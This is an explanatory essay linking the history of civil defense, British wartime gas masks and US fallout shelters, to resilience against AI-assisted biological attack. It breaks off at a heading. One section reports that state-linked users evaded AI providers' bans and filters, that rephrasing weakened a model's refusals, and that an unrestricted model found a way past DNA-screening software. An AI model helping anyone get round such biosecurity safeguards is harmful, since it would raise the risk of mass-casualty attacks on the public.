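# Civil defense history and resilience against AI-assisted biological catastrophe

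## Civil defense and the threat of AI-assisted biological attack

Civil defense consists of measures that protect civilians and keep society working during and after an attack or disaster. It includes gas masks, air-raid shelters, warning sirens, evacuation plans and reserves of medicine. Officials may run the programs, but their success depends on ordinary people putting on the masks and going to the shelters. Most of these programs prepared for bombs, poison gas or nuclear war. In the 2020s, biologists, AI companies and security officials began to warn of AI-assisted biological attacks, in which people deliberately release a pathogen or toxin after using AI systems to help plan the release or to help obtain or design the agent.

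### From air-raid precautions to national resilience

Civil defense grew out of the bombing of cities. When Germany bombed England in the First World War, people had no organized protection and found shelter as best they could, according to the Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Civil Defense*. In the 1930s, British planners expected far worse attacks, including gas. The government set up an Air Raid Precautions Department in 1935, and a 1937 act required local authorities to prepare. In the United States, President Roosevelt created an Office of Civilian Defense in 1941, but interest faded as soon as the war ended, and the Truman administration abolished the office in 1945. Interest revived after the Soviet nuclear test of 1949. The Civil Defense Act of 1950 gave the federal government broad powers over population movement, public order and preparedness. A new Federal Civil Defense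 Administration spent the decade on shelter guidance, warning systems, drills and films for children.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which President Carter founded in 1979, at first concentrated on nuclear attack. After the Cold War, it became mainly a relief agency for disasters such as hurricanes and floods. Congress repealed the 1950 act in 1994 and moved its remaining powers into the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law. *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (Thomas, Shelton et al., 2026), a study from the research organization CNA, describes those powers as largely dormant ever since. In 2011, a presidential directive made "all-hazards" planning the national rule, with a single framework for storms, terrorism, pandemics, cyberattacks and industrial accidents. The Trump administration broke with that rule in a new National Resilience Strategy in June 2026.

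The White House issued its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) seventeen months after the outgoing Biden administration issued its own *National Resilience Strategy* (2025). The 2026 strategy declares that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and shifts responsibilities to states, industry, and households. States are to pay for their own emergency staff and keep reliable stockpiles, industry is to be able to raise production in a crisis, and households are to hold basic supplies and insurance. The federal government remains responsible for events that no state can manage alone. A contagious release would surely be one of those, yet much of what people would need in the first days would have to come from state stockpiles or their own supplies. The strategy covers cyberattacks and even space weather but mentions neither pandemics nor biological attack. It also calls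 for a National Risk Register built on realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", but does not specify which category an AI-assisted biological attack would fall into.

The CNA study instead faults all-hazards planning for lacking a distinct scenario for an attack by another state. Thomas and colleagues want a national "total defense" plan in which the military, government, companies and citizens share the work. They focus mostly on long, widespread infrastructure failures, but their point about mutual aid applies more strongly to an epidemic. When Hurricane Helene hit six states in September 2024, each state ran its own emergency operations center, and state and local agencies struggled to keep operating around the clock. Mutual aid arrangements above the state level were not designed for so many competing demands at once. In a pandemic, states may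 have no neighbors with resources to spare.

### What AI may change for defenders

Biological weapons used to require years of specialist training or the resources of a state. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND, an American policy research institute, sees AI as widening the range of possible attackers, from lone individuals to state-backed groups. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, attributes much of the risk to the combination of general AI agents and specialized biological software, which the agents can now operate. Together they may have abilities that testing either one alone would not reveal.

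Defenders would have more trouble with a modified agent than with a known agent released by a new kind of attacker, because stockpiled vaccines and drugs work against particular, known diseases. Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, including in ways that defeat existing drugs. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) illustrates the pace of change with protein design. Perhaps one in a thousand computer-designed proteins worked when tested in 2022, and about half did by 2025. A small team can therefore do protein design that once required a large program, and he expects the team size and resources needed to modify a virus to keep falling as well.

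Cheaper and faster preparation would also make it easier to plan several releases, in different cities or with different agents. This claim rests more on inference than on evidence, but it matters for civil defense planning because a reserve sized for one outbreak in one region runs out quickly when other regions need it just as much.

### The evidence as of late 2026

AI companies publish their own risk assessments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, though it said the second judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. In September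 it reached the same conclusion about Fable 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, which is below its top level.

These companies are evaluating their own products, and their evaluations are hard to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside critique, noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that require a lot of human labor. The most recent automated test that the reviewers could find for the higher threshold was from May.

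SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk before release, provides a partly independent view. Its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, especially what to do when an experiment goes wrong. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that in 2025 expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. In April 2026 SecureBio (2026) tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52 percent and beat every expert who had taken the test. The next model outscored every human expert on all four of the organization's knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The testers judged that the model gave real help even to experts, although a person still had to supply judgment and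 perspective.

Tests of this kind measure what a model could do for someone. There was almost no evidence about what people actually ask for until September 2026, when Anthropic published five cases from its own records in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). All the users had evaded the company's ban on service to their countries. Their projects concerned a mosquito-borne virus, bird flu, relatives of smallpox and, in two cases, toxins. They were working scientists, most had some state backing, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm.

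How much Claude helped varied. Filters blocked the original requests about the mosquito-borne virus and limited the bird flu researcher to older, weaker models, whose contribution Anthropic rates as mainly clerical. They did not stop another user from having a current model draft an entire grant application on the relatives of smallpox in about an hour. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company takes these findings as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get around its controls, but explicitly says the cases do not show an imminent threat. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina described the people in the same five cases as "already trying to use AI to do harm", which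 the published record does not establish.

By August 2026, scientists had also grown viruses that AI had designed. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Steph Guerra (2026), who led the RAND study, treats this as an early warning and argues that there is still time to build a layered defense before such abilities are clearly advanced. Kaelber accepts that the threat belongs in any biodefense strategy but denies that present tools can invent a virus "from whole cloth". Their disagreement is probably partly about what counts as "novel".

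### The skeptics

The skeptics' case rests on the physical work of making a weapon. In the Portside article, Jetelina and her fellow epidemiologist Claire Dillavou grant that AI speeds up reading, planning and design, but they expect that someone will still have to grow, modify and handle a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory for the foreseeable future. They say nobody knows how much of the barrier is knowledge, which AI supplies, and how much is manual skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts, which it mostly does not. Kaelber similarly argues that AI will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain.

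Some specialists doubt that AI would help even with designing a virus. Kaelber names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both know AI and have experience designing synthetic viruses, among the biologists who dismiss the danger. According to Kaelber, the skeptics' argument is that virus design is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best people can do, and that even a government would need more top experts than it could practically assemble. Kaelber thinks this view breeds complacency. He is equally impatient with people who imagine a superhuman intelligence inventing a virus that ends civilization. Quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

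Biology may also impose limits. Jetelina and Dillavou write that viruses tend to be very lethal or very contagious, but seldom both. Ebola can kill up to 90 percent of the people it infects but needs close contact to spread, while measles spreads more easily than any other virus and kills comparatively few. This trade-off holds in general, but smallpox was an exception. It killed around three in ten of the people it infected and still spread around the world for centuries.

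A model's test scores also don't directly show whether it could help someone make a working weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that multiple-choice and short-answer tests made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Answering a question about an experiment is very different from carrying one out. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the models it tested gave better answers on biology than before but still struggled to complete a laboratory design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Question-and-answer tests can also understate the risk, since they usually record a single answer, whereas a real user can question a model for weeks.

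The skeptics are more convincing about untrained people working alone, who lack a laboratory and practical skills, than about people who already have both. Every user in Anthropic's five cases was a scientist, and the main benefit AI offered them was saving time. Guerra herself told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". A defender can accept that assessment and still want to know what would happen if one were crossed.

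### Why prevention may not be enough

Two safeguards make it harder to use an AI system to carry out a biological attack. AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them, and companies that make DNA to order can screen those orders for dangerous sequences. Both safeguards are worth having, although some dangerous requests and orders still get through.

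Refusal rates vary widely between models. On SecureBio's refusal test, the best performers refuse more than 90 percent of high-risk prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent. SecureBio found that harmless-sounding wording could weaken GPT-5.5's refusals, and that some refusals still contained part of the answer. The testers concluded that the model's refusals probably limit beginners more than experienced people, which is a problem for anyone worried about trained attackers. The operators of one platform in the Anthropic cases regained access within days of a ban and rerouted sensitive questions to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic also warns that when a rival developer copies a model's abilities by training on its answers, the copy lacks the original's safeguards.

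Anthropic has responded by restricting access by identity. It launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, and in November 2026 it kept strong biology safeguards on the public model while letting vetted organizations apply for a version with fuller access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These restrictions close some gaps, but only in one company's products. Kaelber doubts that stronger chatbot safeguards or slower development would forestall biological threats, because the programs that matter most for biological design are not chatbots.

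DNA screening also has weaknesses. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals against screening software, and on most attempts the model identified a known way past one commercial product. The method would be inconvenient in practice, and the public version of the model declined the task. Legal safeguards are also weak. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) observed that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that nothing in the law would have compelled it to. She also found gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research.

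Neither barrier constrains a government with its own laboratories or prevents a natural epidemic. The US intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that several states probably maintain active offensive biological or chemical weapons programs, an assessment that Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites as a reason for caution. The remaining defense in all these cases is resilience, the capacity to notice an outbreak, protect people from it and keep essential services going. Resilience may also deter some attackers, and the case for it does not depend on settling the argument about AI. Kaelber, who rejects both the alarmed and the dismissive view, calls the ability to counter pandemics of already known viruses the cornerstone of defense against AI-related biological risk.

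### Three questions for the historical record

Governments have been trying to make their populations resilient for ninety years. Because their programs differ so much in purpose and period, it helps to compare them by how many people used the protection, how much it cost relative to the safety it provided, and how it affected public trust.

Uptake is the share of the intended population that obtains a protective measure and uses it correctly when needed. It is a stricter standard than the number of items a government distributes. If 90 percent of households receive a mask, half of those households can find it in an emergency, and two thirds of those that find it fit it properly, uptake is 30 percent. Many programs never faced the attack they prepared for, so their uptake in a real attack is often unknown and has to be estimated from drills, surveys and false alarms.

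The cost of a protective measure is only meaningful when compared with the protection it provides. An expensive measure that lasts fifty years may be better value than a cheap one that fails against the most likely attack. The benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on the probability of an attack that may never happen. The full cost also includes storage, replacement and training, which governments tend to forget after the first purchase.

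Trust is the least tangible of the three and may outlast the equipment. Every request to prepare uses some of a government's credibility. If the danger never appears, people may feel protected or foolish, and if the measure itself injures someone, they may refuse the next one. Trust in turn affects uptake, because people seldom wear a mask or accept a vaccine on the advice of officials they don't believe.

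### Where the comparison is weak

The older programs offer limited lessons for contagious disease, which behaves differently from bombs and gas. An explosion is over in seconds. A gas cloud usually disperses within hours, and people outside its path are safe. Radioactive fallout travels farther and can keep people indoors for days or weeks, but it weakens on a known schedule. A contagious pathogen spreads wherever its hosts go, can arrive in several waves and may stay for years. Protective equipment must therefore be usable for much longer. A mask that people will tolerate for an hour in a cellar is harder to tolerate for a nurse who must wear one through every shift for months.

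Contagion also changes whom a measure protects. Suppose that each infected person would infect two others, and that 60 percent of the population wears protection that cuts the wearer's own risk by 90 percent. If people mix evenly, each case now produces 2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.92 new ones. The outbreak shrinks because this number is below one, so the 40 percent who did nothing also benefit. In a gas attack, the same uptake would leave them as exposed as before. If the pathogen were twice as contagious, each case would produce 1.84 new ones, and the outbreak would keep growing, though more slowly than without protection. Modest uptake can therefore do far more good against a disease than against gas, or fail to stop the disease, depending on how contagious the pathogen is, which nobody knows on the first day.

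Crowded public shelters protect people from blast but would help an airborne infection spread. An epidemic does, however, give defenders more time than an air raid. People under a bomber have minutes to act, whereas an epidemic takes weeks or months to reach most of its victims. Supplies handed out after the first cases can therefore still protect the majority if someone notices the outbreak early enough. Some biological agents, such as anthrax, hardly ever pass from one person to another. An anthrax release would look much more like the gas attack that Britain prepared for in the 1930s.

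## Gas masks for British civilians, 1938–1945

By the time Britain went to war in September 1939, the government had given free gas masks to nearly every civilian. Germany never dropped gas on the country. Over the next six years, people kept, carried, lost and occasionally wore their masks, while observers in the street counted how many people had them.

### The decision to protect everyone

In July 1935 the government had still not decided who should have masks. When a member of Parliament asked for free distribution so that nobody would go unprotected for lack of money, the Home Office replied only that it was considering the question, according to Hansard (1935), the official record of Parliament. Feminists, socialists, scientists and Quakers opposed the civil defense measures published that year. Susan Grayzel's history *The Age of the Gas Mask* (2022) credits Italy's use of chemical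 weapons in Ethiopia with changing the debate.

*The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy, describes how planners forecast casualties by assuming fifty for every ton of bombs they expected, a ratio taken from the raids of 1917–18. By 1937 they were assuming 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured in sixty days. They also expected mass panic, though Titmuss found little basis for that fear except "instinctive opinion". The Home Secretary told the Commons that the main aim of the Air Raid Precautions Bill was to insure the country against panic, so the masks had a psychological purpose from the start.

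In April 1936 the British government promised free masks to everyone in areas exposed to attack. Like Israel's plan half a century later, the British plan paired the mask with a sealed room. The minister explained that people were to stay in a gas-proofed room, and that the mask was mainly for those whom a raid caught outside or whose room had been damaged (Hansard, 1936). Two months earlier the MP William Gallacher had asked whether the mask would give only an "illusion of protection". The official answer was that it would last at least 15 minutes in the highest concentrations anyone was likely to meet and several hours in ordinary ones (Hansard, 1936).

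A factory at Blackburn began assembling the masks in January 1937, starting at 150,000 a week with a target of half a million, according to the newspaper article *England Preparing Against Air Raids*. Even at the target rate, 40 million masks would take 80 weeks to make. The government could equip people in the crisis of September 1938 only because production had begun about twenty months earlier. By then the whole stock of 40 million had cost about £6 million, or three shillings a mask, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Not Efficient* (1938). That press estimate seems to leave out the labor of storing, fitting and inspecting the masks.

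### Fitting a nation in a week

On 24 September 1938, while Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain was in Germany negotiating over Czechoslovakia, the Home Office asked local authorities to start distributing gas masks. People lined up across the country on what became known as "Gas Mask Sunday". *Keep Calm and Carry One*, by the historian Mats Fridlund, puts the number issued during the crisis at 35 million. For many people, the mask in its cardboard box was the first physical sign that war might come. One woman who walked in on her family's fitting remembered wondering whether things were really that bad.

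The mask was a sheet of thin rubber with a transparent window and a metal canister, which held charcoal to absorb gases and pads to catch fine particles. It came in small, medium and large. Fitters tested the seal by holding paper to the end of the canister while the wearer breathed in. If the paper stuck, the seal was good. Civil defense workers received sturdier models for longer exposure. None of these masks protected the body from the war gases that burn skin. Instructions published in 1941 and reproduced by The National Archives told people to turn up their collars, put up an umbrella and rub ointment into any splash.

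Small children had to wait longer for gas masks. Ministers said in April 1936 that they were developing something for babies, but during the Munich crisis many of those who could not wear the standard mask still had no suitable one. *Unveiling the Gas Mask* (Grayzel, 2022) connects this failure with the urgency of the following months. In March 1939 the government ordered 1.4 million "baby helmets" and had 1.3 million small children's masks in production, according to British Official Wireless' *Gas War Dangers*. The helmet enclosed the baby's head and body, and an adult had to keep pumping air through the filter by hand, so a parent alone with two babies would have been in serious difficulty.

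Local authorities had received more than 46 million masks by the end of May 1939, according to Hansard (1939). The National Archives says 38 million had been handed out by September, and Fridlund writes that the government was preparing and issuing some 50 million as war broke out. These totals probably differ because only some include reserves. By any of them, the government had almost managed to provide every civilian with a mask.

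Whether the masks worked was less certain. Ministers claimed that the masks gave "complete protection" if people looked after them. In August 1938 the *Daily Express* newspaper had put fourteen volunteers in official masks, checked the fit, and exposed them to two arsenic-based smokes for up to ten minutes. Only one was fully protected, and seven left early. A newspaper's test of fourteen people is weak evidence about 40 million masks, and the smokes were irritants that the paper described as non-lethal. But the test did expose a plausible weak point, because smoke consists of fine particles, which charcoal does not stop.

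### Counting the cardboard boxes

The government told people to carry their masks everywhere. Mass-Observation, a social research organization that reported to the government, measured whether they did. Its full-time staff and volunteers counted people with and without masks in streets and public places in London and the provinces. The counts ran from September 1939 to early 1943, according to the Mass-Observation Archive's catalogue *Gas Masks 1939*. Few civil defense programs have left such a nearly continuous record of public behavior.

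At the outbreak of war about three in four Londoners carried a mask, but the habit began to fade within weeks. By November people named the mask as one of the main nuisances of wartime, and a Glasgow office girl stopped taking hers on errands after her colleagues teased her. By spring 1940 so few people carried masks that Mass-Observation stopped calculating percentages and counted individuals instead.

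More people carried their masks again when Germany invaded Norway and Denmark in April 1940, when it attacked the Low Countries in May, and when the bombing of London began in September. These increases were brief and probably uneven. Gavin Mortimer recounts in the *Spectator* that vans with loudspeakers toured towns in May, but a local paper in Crawley reported very few masks afterward. George Orwell, who refused to carry one himself, guessed in June that about 20 percent of Londoners still did. A radio appeal and a leaflet in spring 1941 produced another temporary increase. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June, the share of people carrying masks fell to about 10 percent, and a campaign of 400,000 posters hardly raised it. In August 1942 the government announced that people no longer needed to carry masks, even in London, and the practice almost disappeared.

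An observer in the street could see a box but not what was in it. Many cases held sandwiches or make-up, which would inflate the count, while handbags with a hidden compartment for the mask would lower it. Mass-Observation had to give its observers a written definition of "doubtfuls". The largest omission was probably people who owned two or three masks and kept one at home and another at the office, so they were protected for most of the day without carrying one. Anyone at home at night was also within reach of a mask. The 10 percent figure is therefore a fair guide to the share of people who would have had masks in a daytime attack on a shopping street, but it is too low for a night raid on homes.

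The count also doesn't measure fit, so it includes people carrying masks that are the wrong size or have perished seals, who add nothing to uptake.

### Why people stopped carrying them

Mass-Observation at first took mask-carrying as a sign of good morale, then decided in 1941 that it was associated with anxiety. A Glasgow psychologist, P. E. Vernon, found instead that it was associated with support for the government and a habit of obeying instructions. Officials at the Ministry of Information thought it dangerous to infer morale at all from counts of people carrying masks, and Mass-Observation's change of view gives their position some support.

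People who thought gas would never come carried their masks as often as everyone else. Some who did expect gas had no confidence in the mask. In a London survey in March 1941, almost half of respondents thought Germany would use gas, and more than 10 percent had little faith in their masks. One suspected that the mask's real purpose was to make people "die quieter". The survey appears to rest on about 50 replies collected on a single day, so the doubters may have numbered only five or six. But belief and behavior were only loosely related in every version of the data, and Mass-Observation came to think that regular carriers used the mask as a kind of psychological weapon.

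In *Home Front Propaganda*, a secret wartime paper, Ministry of Information staff argued that the poster campaign had failed because people had judged the danger sensibly. With the German air force busy in Russia, raids were less likely, and people trusted the government to order them to carry masks if gas became imminent. The staff wrote that it would have been reasonable to ask people to have their masks inspected during the lull, but not to ask them to carry them. In 1940, Mass-Observation had feared that once the habit of carrying masks lapsed, it would be hard to revive when the attack came. The increases in mask-carrying in 1940 partly support the Ministry's view. People did start carrying masks again after bad news, though never in the numbers of September 1939, but a surprise attack would have come without any bad news to prompt them.

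The same paper recommended compulsion wherever a result was essential. Householders had grumbled about blacking out their windows but complied, with the help of a few prosecutions, whereas a campaign asking people to wear something white in the dark failed completely. The staff thought appeals were weakest when they asked for something nobody yet did, such as wearing a transparent mask when one had a cold, a request governments later made of whole populations in the COVID-19 pandemic. Britain never made it compulsory to carry a gas mask. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, refused in August 1940 to make it an offense to go without one, preferring to rely on "the good sense of the public", according to Hansard (1940). He added that he had made no estimate of how many people carried them.

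### Tear gas in the high street

Local authorities also ran live tests. In March 1941 they released tear gas in the main shopping area of Kingston, outside London. The Evening Post's *Gas Exercises* (1941) reported that people put on their masks at once, children fastest, and that wardens helped those who could not manage. In Richmond in June 1942, an observer watched masked shoppers queue for new potatoes and thought they behaved as if they had been drilled.

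Richmond's residents had some warning, because the exercise fell in an advertised "Poison Gas Week", with posters in shop windows promising surprise attacks. Bexley, which reported similar success in June 1941, had asked residents beforehand to bring their masks. But in the City of London that August, a test caught many workers on their way home without masks. Pedestrians ran from the gas, and a bus had to wait for it to clear because neither the driver nor the conductor had a mask. The Dominion's *Test Gas Alarm in London* (1941) reported that officials were nevertheless "pleasantly surprised" at how many people were carrying masks.

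People who had a mask with them could evidently put it on quickly, at least in mild gas and with wardens nearby. The weak point was that people did not always have their masks with them. None of these reports gives the number of masks that sealed properly, but Herbert Morrison, Anderson's successor, told Parliament in July 1942 that the exercises had let wardens correct defects in masks and fitting (Hansard, 1942). These corrections may have been the exercises' most useful result. The exercises also had minor drawbacks. MPs worried about invalids and children, and one of 35 cinema workers who went through a training chamber in West Bromwich fell ill later that day.

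### Why Germany never used gas

Universal distribution of masks may help explain why Britain suffered no gas attacks, since an enemy gains less from gas when every target has a mask. The usual rival explanation is that Germany feared retaliation. Elmbridge Museum's *WW2 Discovery Box Teachers Notes* (2021) give that explanation and add that the masks would probably have offered little protection anyway. The notes cite no German documents, and settling the question would require evidence of what German leaders thought.

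British leaders' actions suggest that fear of reprisal did more than masks to deter Germany from using gas. In May 1942 Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use its air power to spread gas warfare across military targets in Germany. British masks could not protect anyone in Russia, so this threat relied wholly on fear of reprisal. Three months later the government told Londoners they could leave their masks at home. Almost nobody carried one for the rest of the war, and Germany still did not attack with gas. Tens of millions of masks remained in people's homes, and German planners might have taken those into account. But Germany had also issued masks to its own population, so if masks were good enough to make gas pointless, Churchill's threat should have lost much of its force.

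The threat of retaliation explains the absence of gas attacks better than the masks do, though the masks may have helped by making British leaders readier to threaten it. The absence of attacks is not evidence that the masks would have worked. The threat of retaliation also deters only an enemy who can be identified and has something to lose, and an attacker who releases a pathogen anonymously may meet neither condition.

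### Asbestos and shelters

The masks mostly harmed the people who made them rather than those who wore them. The particle filter in the early canisters was about 80 percent wool and 20 percent asbestos. *Gas Masks, D-Day and the Asbestos Hazard* (Kazan-Allen, 2014) reports that government scientists at Porton Down estimated in 1989 that some 40 million civilian masks contained asbestos. Manufacturers switched to resin-treated wool during 1940. Women who had made mainly military masks at a factory in Leyland, using the more dangerous blue asbestos, later died of lung and ovarian cancer more often than expected. There was no such excess at Blackburn, which made civilian masks. The Independent reported that former workers at the Boots factories in Nottingham sought compensation decades later, and that the company settled one case while denying liability. The risk to ordinary wearers was probably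 small because they rarely wore the masks. The discovery came far too late to affect wartime trust, but British schools are now officially advised not to let children handle the masks.

The masks cost too little to have taken much money from shelters, which is another charge made against them. The £6 million spent on them was about 1 percent of the £550 million in property damage that a government committee thought possible in the first three weeks of war, and three shillings a head would have bought very little concrete. Home Office witnesses did tell an official inquiry in July 1939 that "the main emphasis" of air-raid precautions at the time of Munich had been against gas, according to a note in *References to Unpublished Sources*, from the official history, but they were describing priorities rather than spending.

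The criticism is stronger if it is that planning for gas drew attention away from other dangers. The first civil defense handbook dealt with gas casualties, and staff spent scarce training time on decontamination. Yet the government based its own casualty forecasts on raids with high explosive, against which masks were useless.

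## Fallout shelters in the United States, 1961 to the 1970s

In 1961 the US government told families that a shelter could save them from the fallout of a nuclear war, but left them to buy or build one. British families, by contrast, had received free gas masks without having to ask. Few American families got a shelter, and by 1963 the market for home shelters had collapsed. The government spent its own money on a cheaper plan, finding and stocking suitable basements in existing buildings.

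### What a fallout shelter does

A nuclear weapon that explodes near the ground throws up soil and debris, which become radioactive, drift with the wind and settle as fallout. A thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 contaminated more than 7,000 square miles. The fallout took about ten hours to reach the edges of that area, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961). People far from an explosion would therefore have some time to take cover.

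Fallout gives off gamma rays, which pass through thin walls but lose strength in heavy material. Officials wanted people to shelter behind two or three feet of concrete or earth, according to ORAU's *The history of fallout shelters in the United States*. About three and a half inches of packed earth stops half the radiation, so two feet cuts it to roughly a hundredth. Engineers call this a protection factor of 100, which is the dose outside divided by the dose inside. Respirators are rated in much the same way. ORAU mistakenly explains the factor as making people 100 times more likely to survive, but the effect on survival depends on how large the dose outside was.

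The radiation from fallout also weakens with time, dropping to about a tenth whenever the time since the explosion grows sevenfold. Suppose that one hour after an explosion, the fallout in a street gives off 1,000 roentgens (the unit of exposure then in use) an hour. The rate falls to 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and about 1 after two weeks. A person who stayed in that street from the first hour would receive about 3,400 roentgens in two weeks, several times a fatal amount. A basement with a protection factor of 10 would reduce the total to about 340, enough to kill some of the occupants. A factor of 100 would reduce it to 34, which would make hardly anyone ill. Planners thought two weeks of supplies would be enough because most of the danger comes early.

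None of this helps against blast or fire. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of a subway station without special water or ventilation, which would make a good blast shelter but a poor fallout shelter. The typical family shelter protected against fallout but not blast, so it could save only people who were far enough away to survive the explosion itself.

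### From Kennedy's speech to the end of the market

The Eisenhower administration had promoted home shelters since 1958 while ruling out any large federal construction program. When President Kennedy took office in 1961, the country had only about 1,500 home shelters, according to Walter Karp's 1980 *American Heritage* article "When Bunkers Last in the Backyard Bloom'd." On July 25, with the Soviet Union threatening Western access to Berlin, Kennedy asked Congress for shelter money in a televised speech to about 50 million people. He said he hoped to let every citizen know what he could do "without delay" to protect his family.

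Officials gave out 22 million copies of a booklet on family shelters, and the Federal Housing Administration agreed to back loans for shelters costing up to $10,000. In September, *Life* magazine printed a letter from Kennedy in an issue about surviving fallout. In *The Struggle to Sell Survival*, the historian Thomas Bishop (2019) traces the shelter trade that followed through company records, salesmen's recollections and letters to the government. He counts 351 government-approved dealers by December, up from 51 in July, and thousands of other firms calling themselves survival specialists. One Las Vegas swimming pool company turned an old pool design upside down and sold it as a shelter.

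Shelter prices ranged from $150 for basic materials to more than $10,000 for a luxury model. A well-known steel kit from Kelsey Hayes, a maker of wheels and brakes, cost $725. People were curious about shelters but rarely bought them. James Cline, who managed a lumber company in Michigan, displayed a Kelsey Hayes shelter that drew more than 2,000 visitors in eight weeks, but he sold only one. James Byrne, a Detroit plywood salesman, spent $20,000 on advertising and offered his door-to-door sellers $100 for every sale, but they sold none. The manufacturer had told him that two men could put up the kit in two to four hours. His workmen took ten hours, and filling the walls with sand would have taken ten more. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he drove the model around on a truck and offered it at a reduced price, but he still found no buyer and eventually gave it away.

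Contractors who built the shelter themselves did better. One Orlando firm reported two sales a day at $2,195 after Kennedy's speech, and a Boston contractor turned customers away. Evidently the kit and the labor of assembling it had put off some potential buyers. These orders did not last either. By May 1962 the president of Chicago's Atomic Shelter Corporation was telling reporters that the market was dead.

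He also estimated that some 600 shelter manufacturers had gone out of business, which is apparently where a figure that historians often repeat comes from. Bishop writes that 600 companies had filed for bankruptcy by the start of 1963, but American Heritage traces the number to that one failed manufacturer's guess. The figure gives a sense of the scale of the collapse, but it is not a count.

The number of shelters is just as uncertain, partly because many owners kept theirs secret. Bishop cites *Consumer Reports* for 200,000 kits sold in 1961 and 1962, but that issue came out in January 1962 and cannot have covered the second year. *Fear of Fallout* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014) gives an estimate of 200,000 shelters in 1965, or one household in 266. A national survey suggests a much higher number. *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs* (Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues, 1964)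 reported that in mid-1963, 31 of 1,433 people, or 2.2 percent, said their family had set up a fallout shelter. A separate Columbia University survey that year found 2 percent.

The two kinds of estimate probably measure different things. Interviewers did not inspect the shelters, so a reinforced corner of a basement could count if its owner thought it was one. Probably about one household in fifty had something it called a shelter, and far fewer had a structure built for the purpose. Many of the shelters would have worked badly. One civil defense official said that 27 of the 30 home shelters he had inspected failed to meet minimum requirements. His account alone cannot establish that his sample was typical, but if it was, only about one household in 450 would have had adequate protection.

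### Why people refused

Cost was the reason salesmen heard most often for not buying a shelter. Byrne's team kept meeting people who could not afford one now or wanted to see how things turned out in Berlin. A Pittsburgh man called it a luxury "out of our reach". But cost explains only part of why so few people had shelters. In the 1963 survey, 2.1 percent of people with incomes of $5,000 or less said they had one, against 2.9 percent of those with $10,000 or more. These are tiny groups, but there is little doubt that most Americans who could have paid for a shelter also did without.

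Many people distrusted the sellers. Arthur Doolittle of Long Island answered an advertisement for a $495 shelter, and a salesman who claimed to speak for the government told him he needed a $2,200 one. Doolittle took out a federally backed loan and paid $1,250. The firm put a frame in his cellar, promised to correct its mistakes, and then disconnected its telephone. A Philadelphia customer noticed halfway through construction that his shelter had no ventilation. The House committee had warned the public about "fly-by-night operators" in September 1961, but dishonest dealers had already hurt honest ones by the time the Federal Trade Commission issued stricter advertising rules that December.

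Other people doubted that survival was possible, or that they would want it. A Boston father asked the Office of Civil Defense, "Why would I take out a loan to bury my family underground?" An Oklahoma man asked a salesman what he was supposed to do after leaving the shelter, and the salesman could only say that a shelter was better than doing nothing.

Bishop gives most weight to a fourth reason, that people disliked treating survival as something to buy. Cline's neighbors accused him of profiteering and warmongering. The columnist James Reston objected that the policy favored the rich over the poor and the homeowner over the renter. People without their own yard or basement had nowhere to put a shelter, and discriminatory lending had kept most nonwhite families out of the suburbs, where houses had yards. In the survey, 2.6 percent of homeowners and 1.5 percent of renters reported having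 a shelter.

The survey is a better guide than Bishop's letters and recollections to how common each attitude was, because people with a grievance are more likely to write to the government than people who have lost interest. Just over 49 percent of respondents said they would rather be in a community shelter during an attack, and just over 40 percent preferred a private one, so the dislike of private shelters was real but far from universal. The share who preferred a private shelter was almost twenty times the share who had one, so many people liked the idea without acting on it.

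### Shutting out the neighbors

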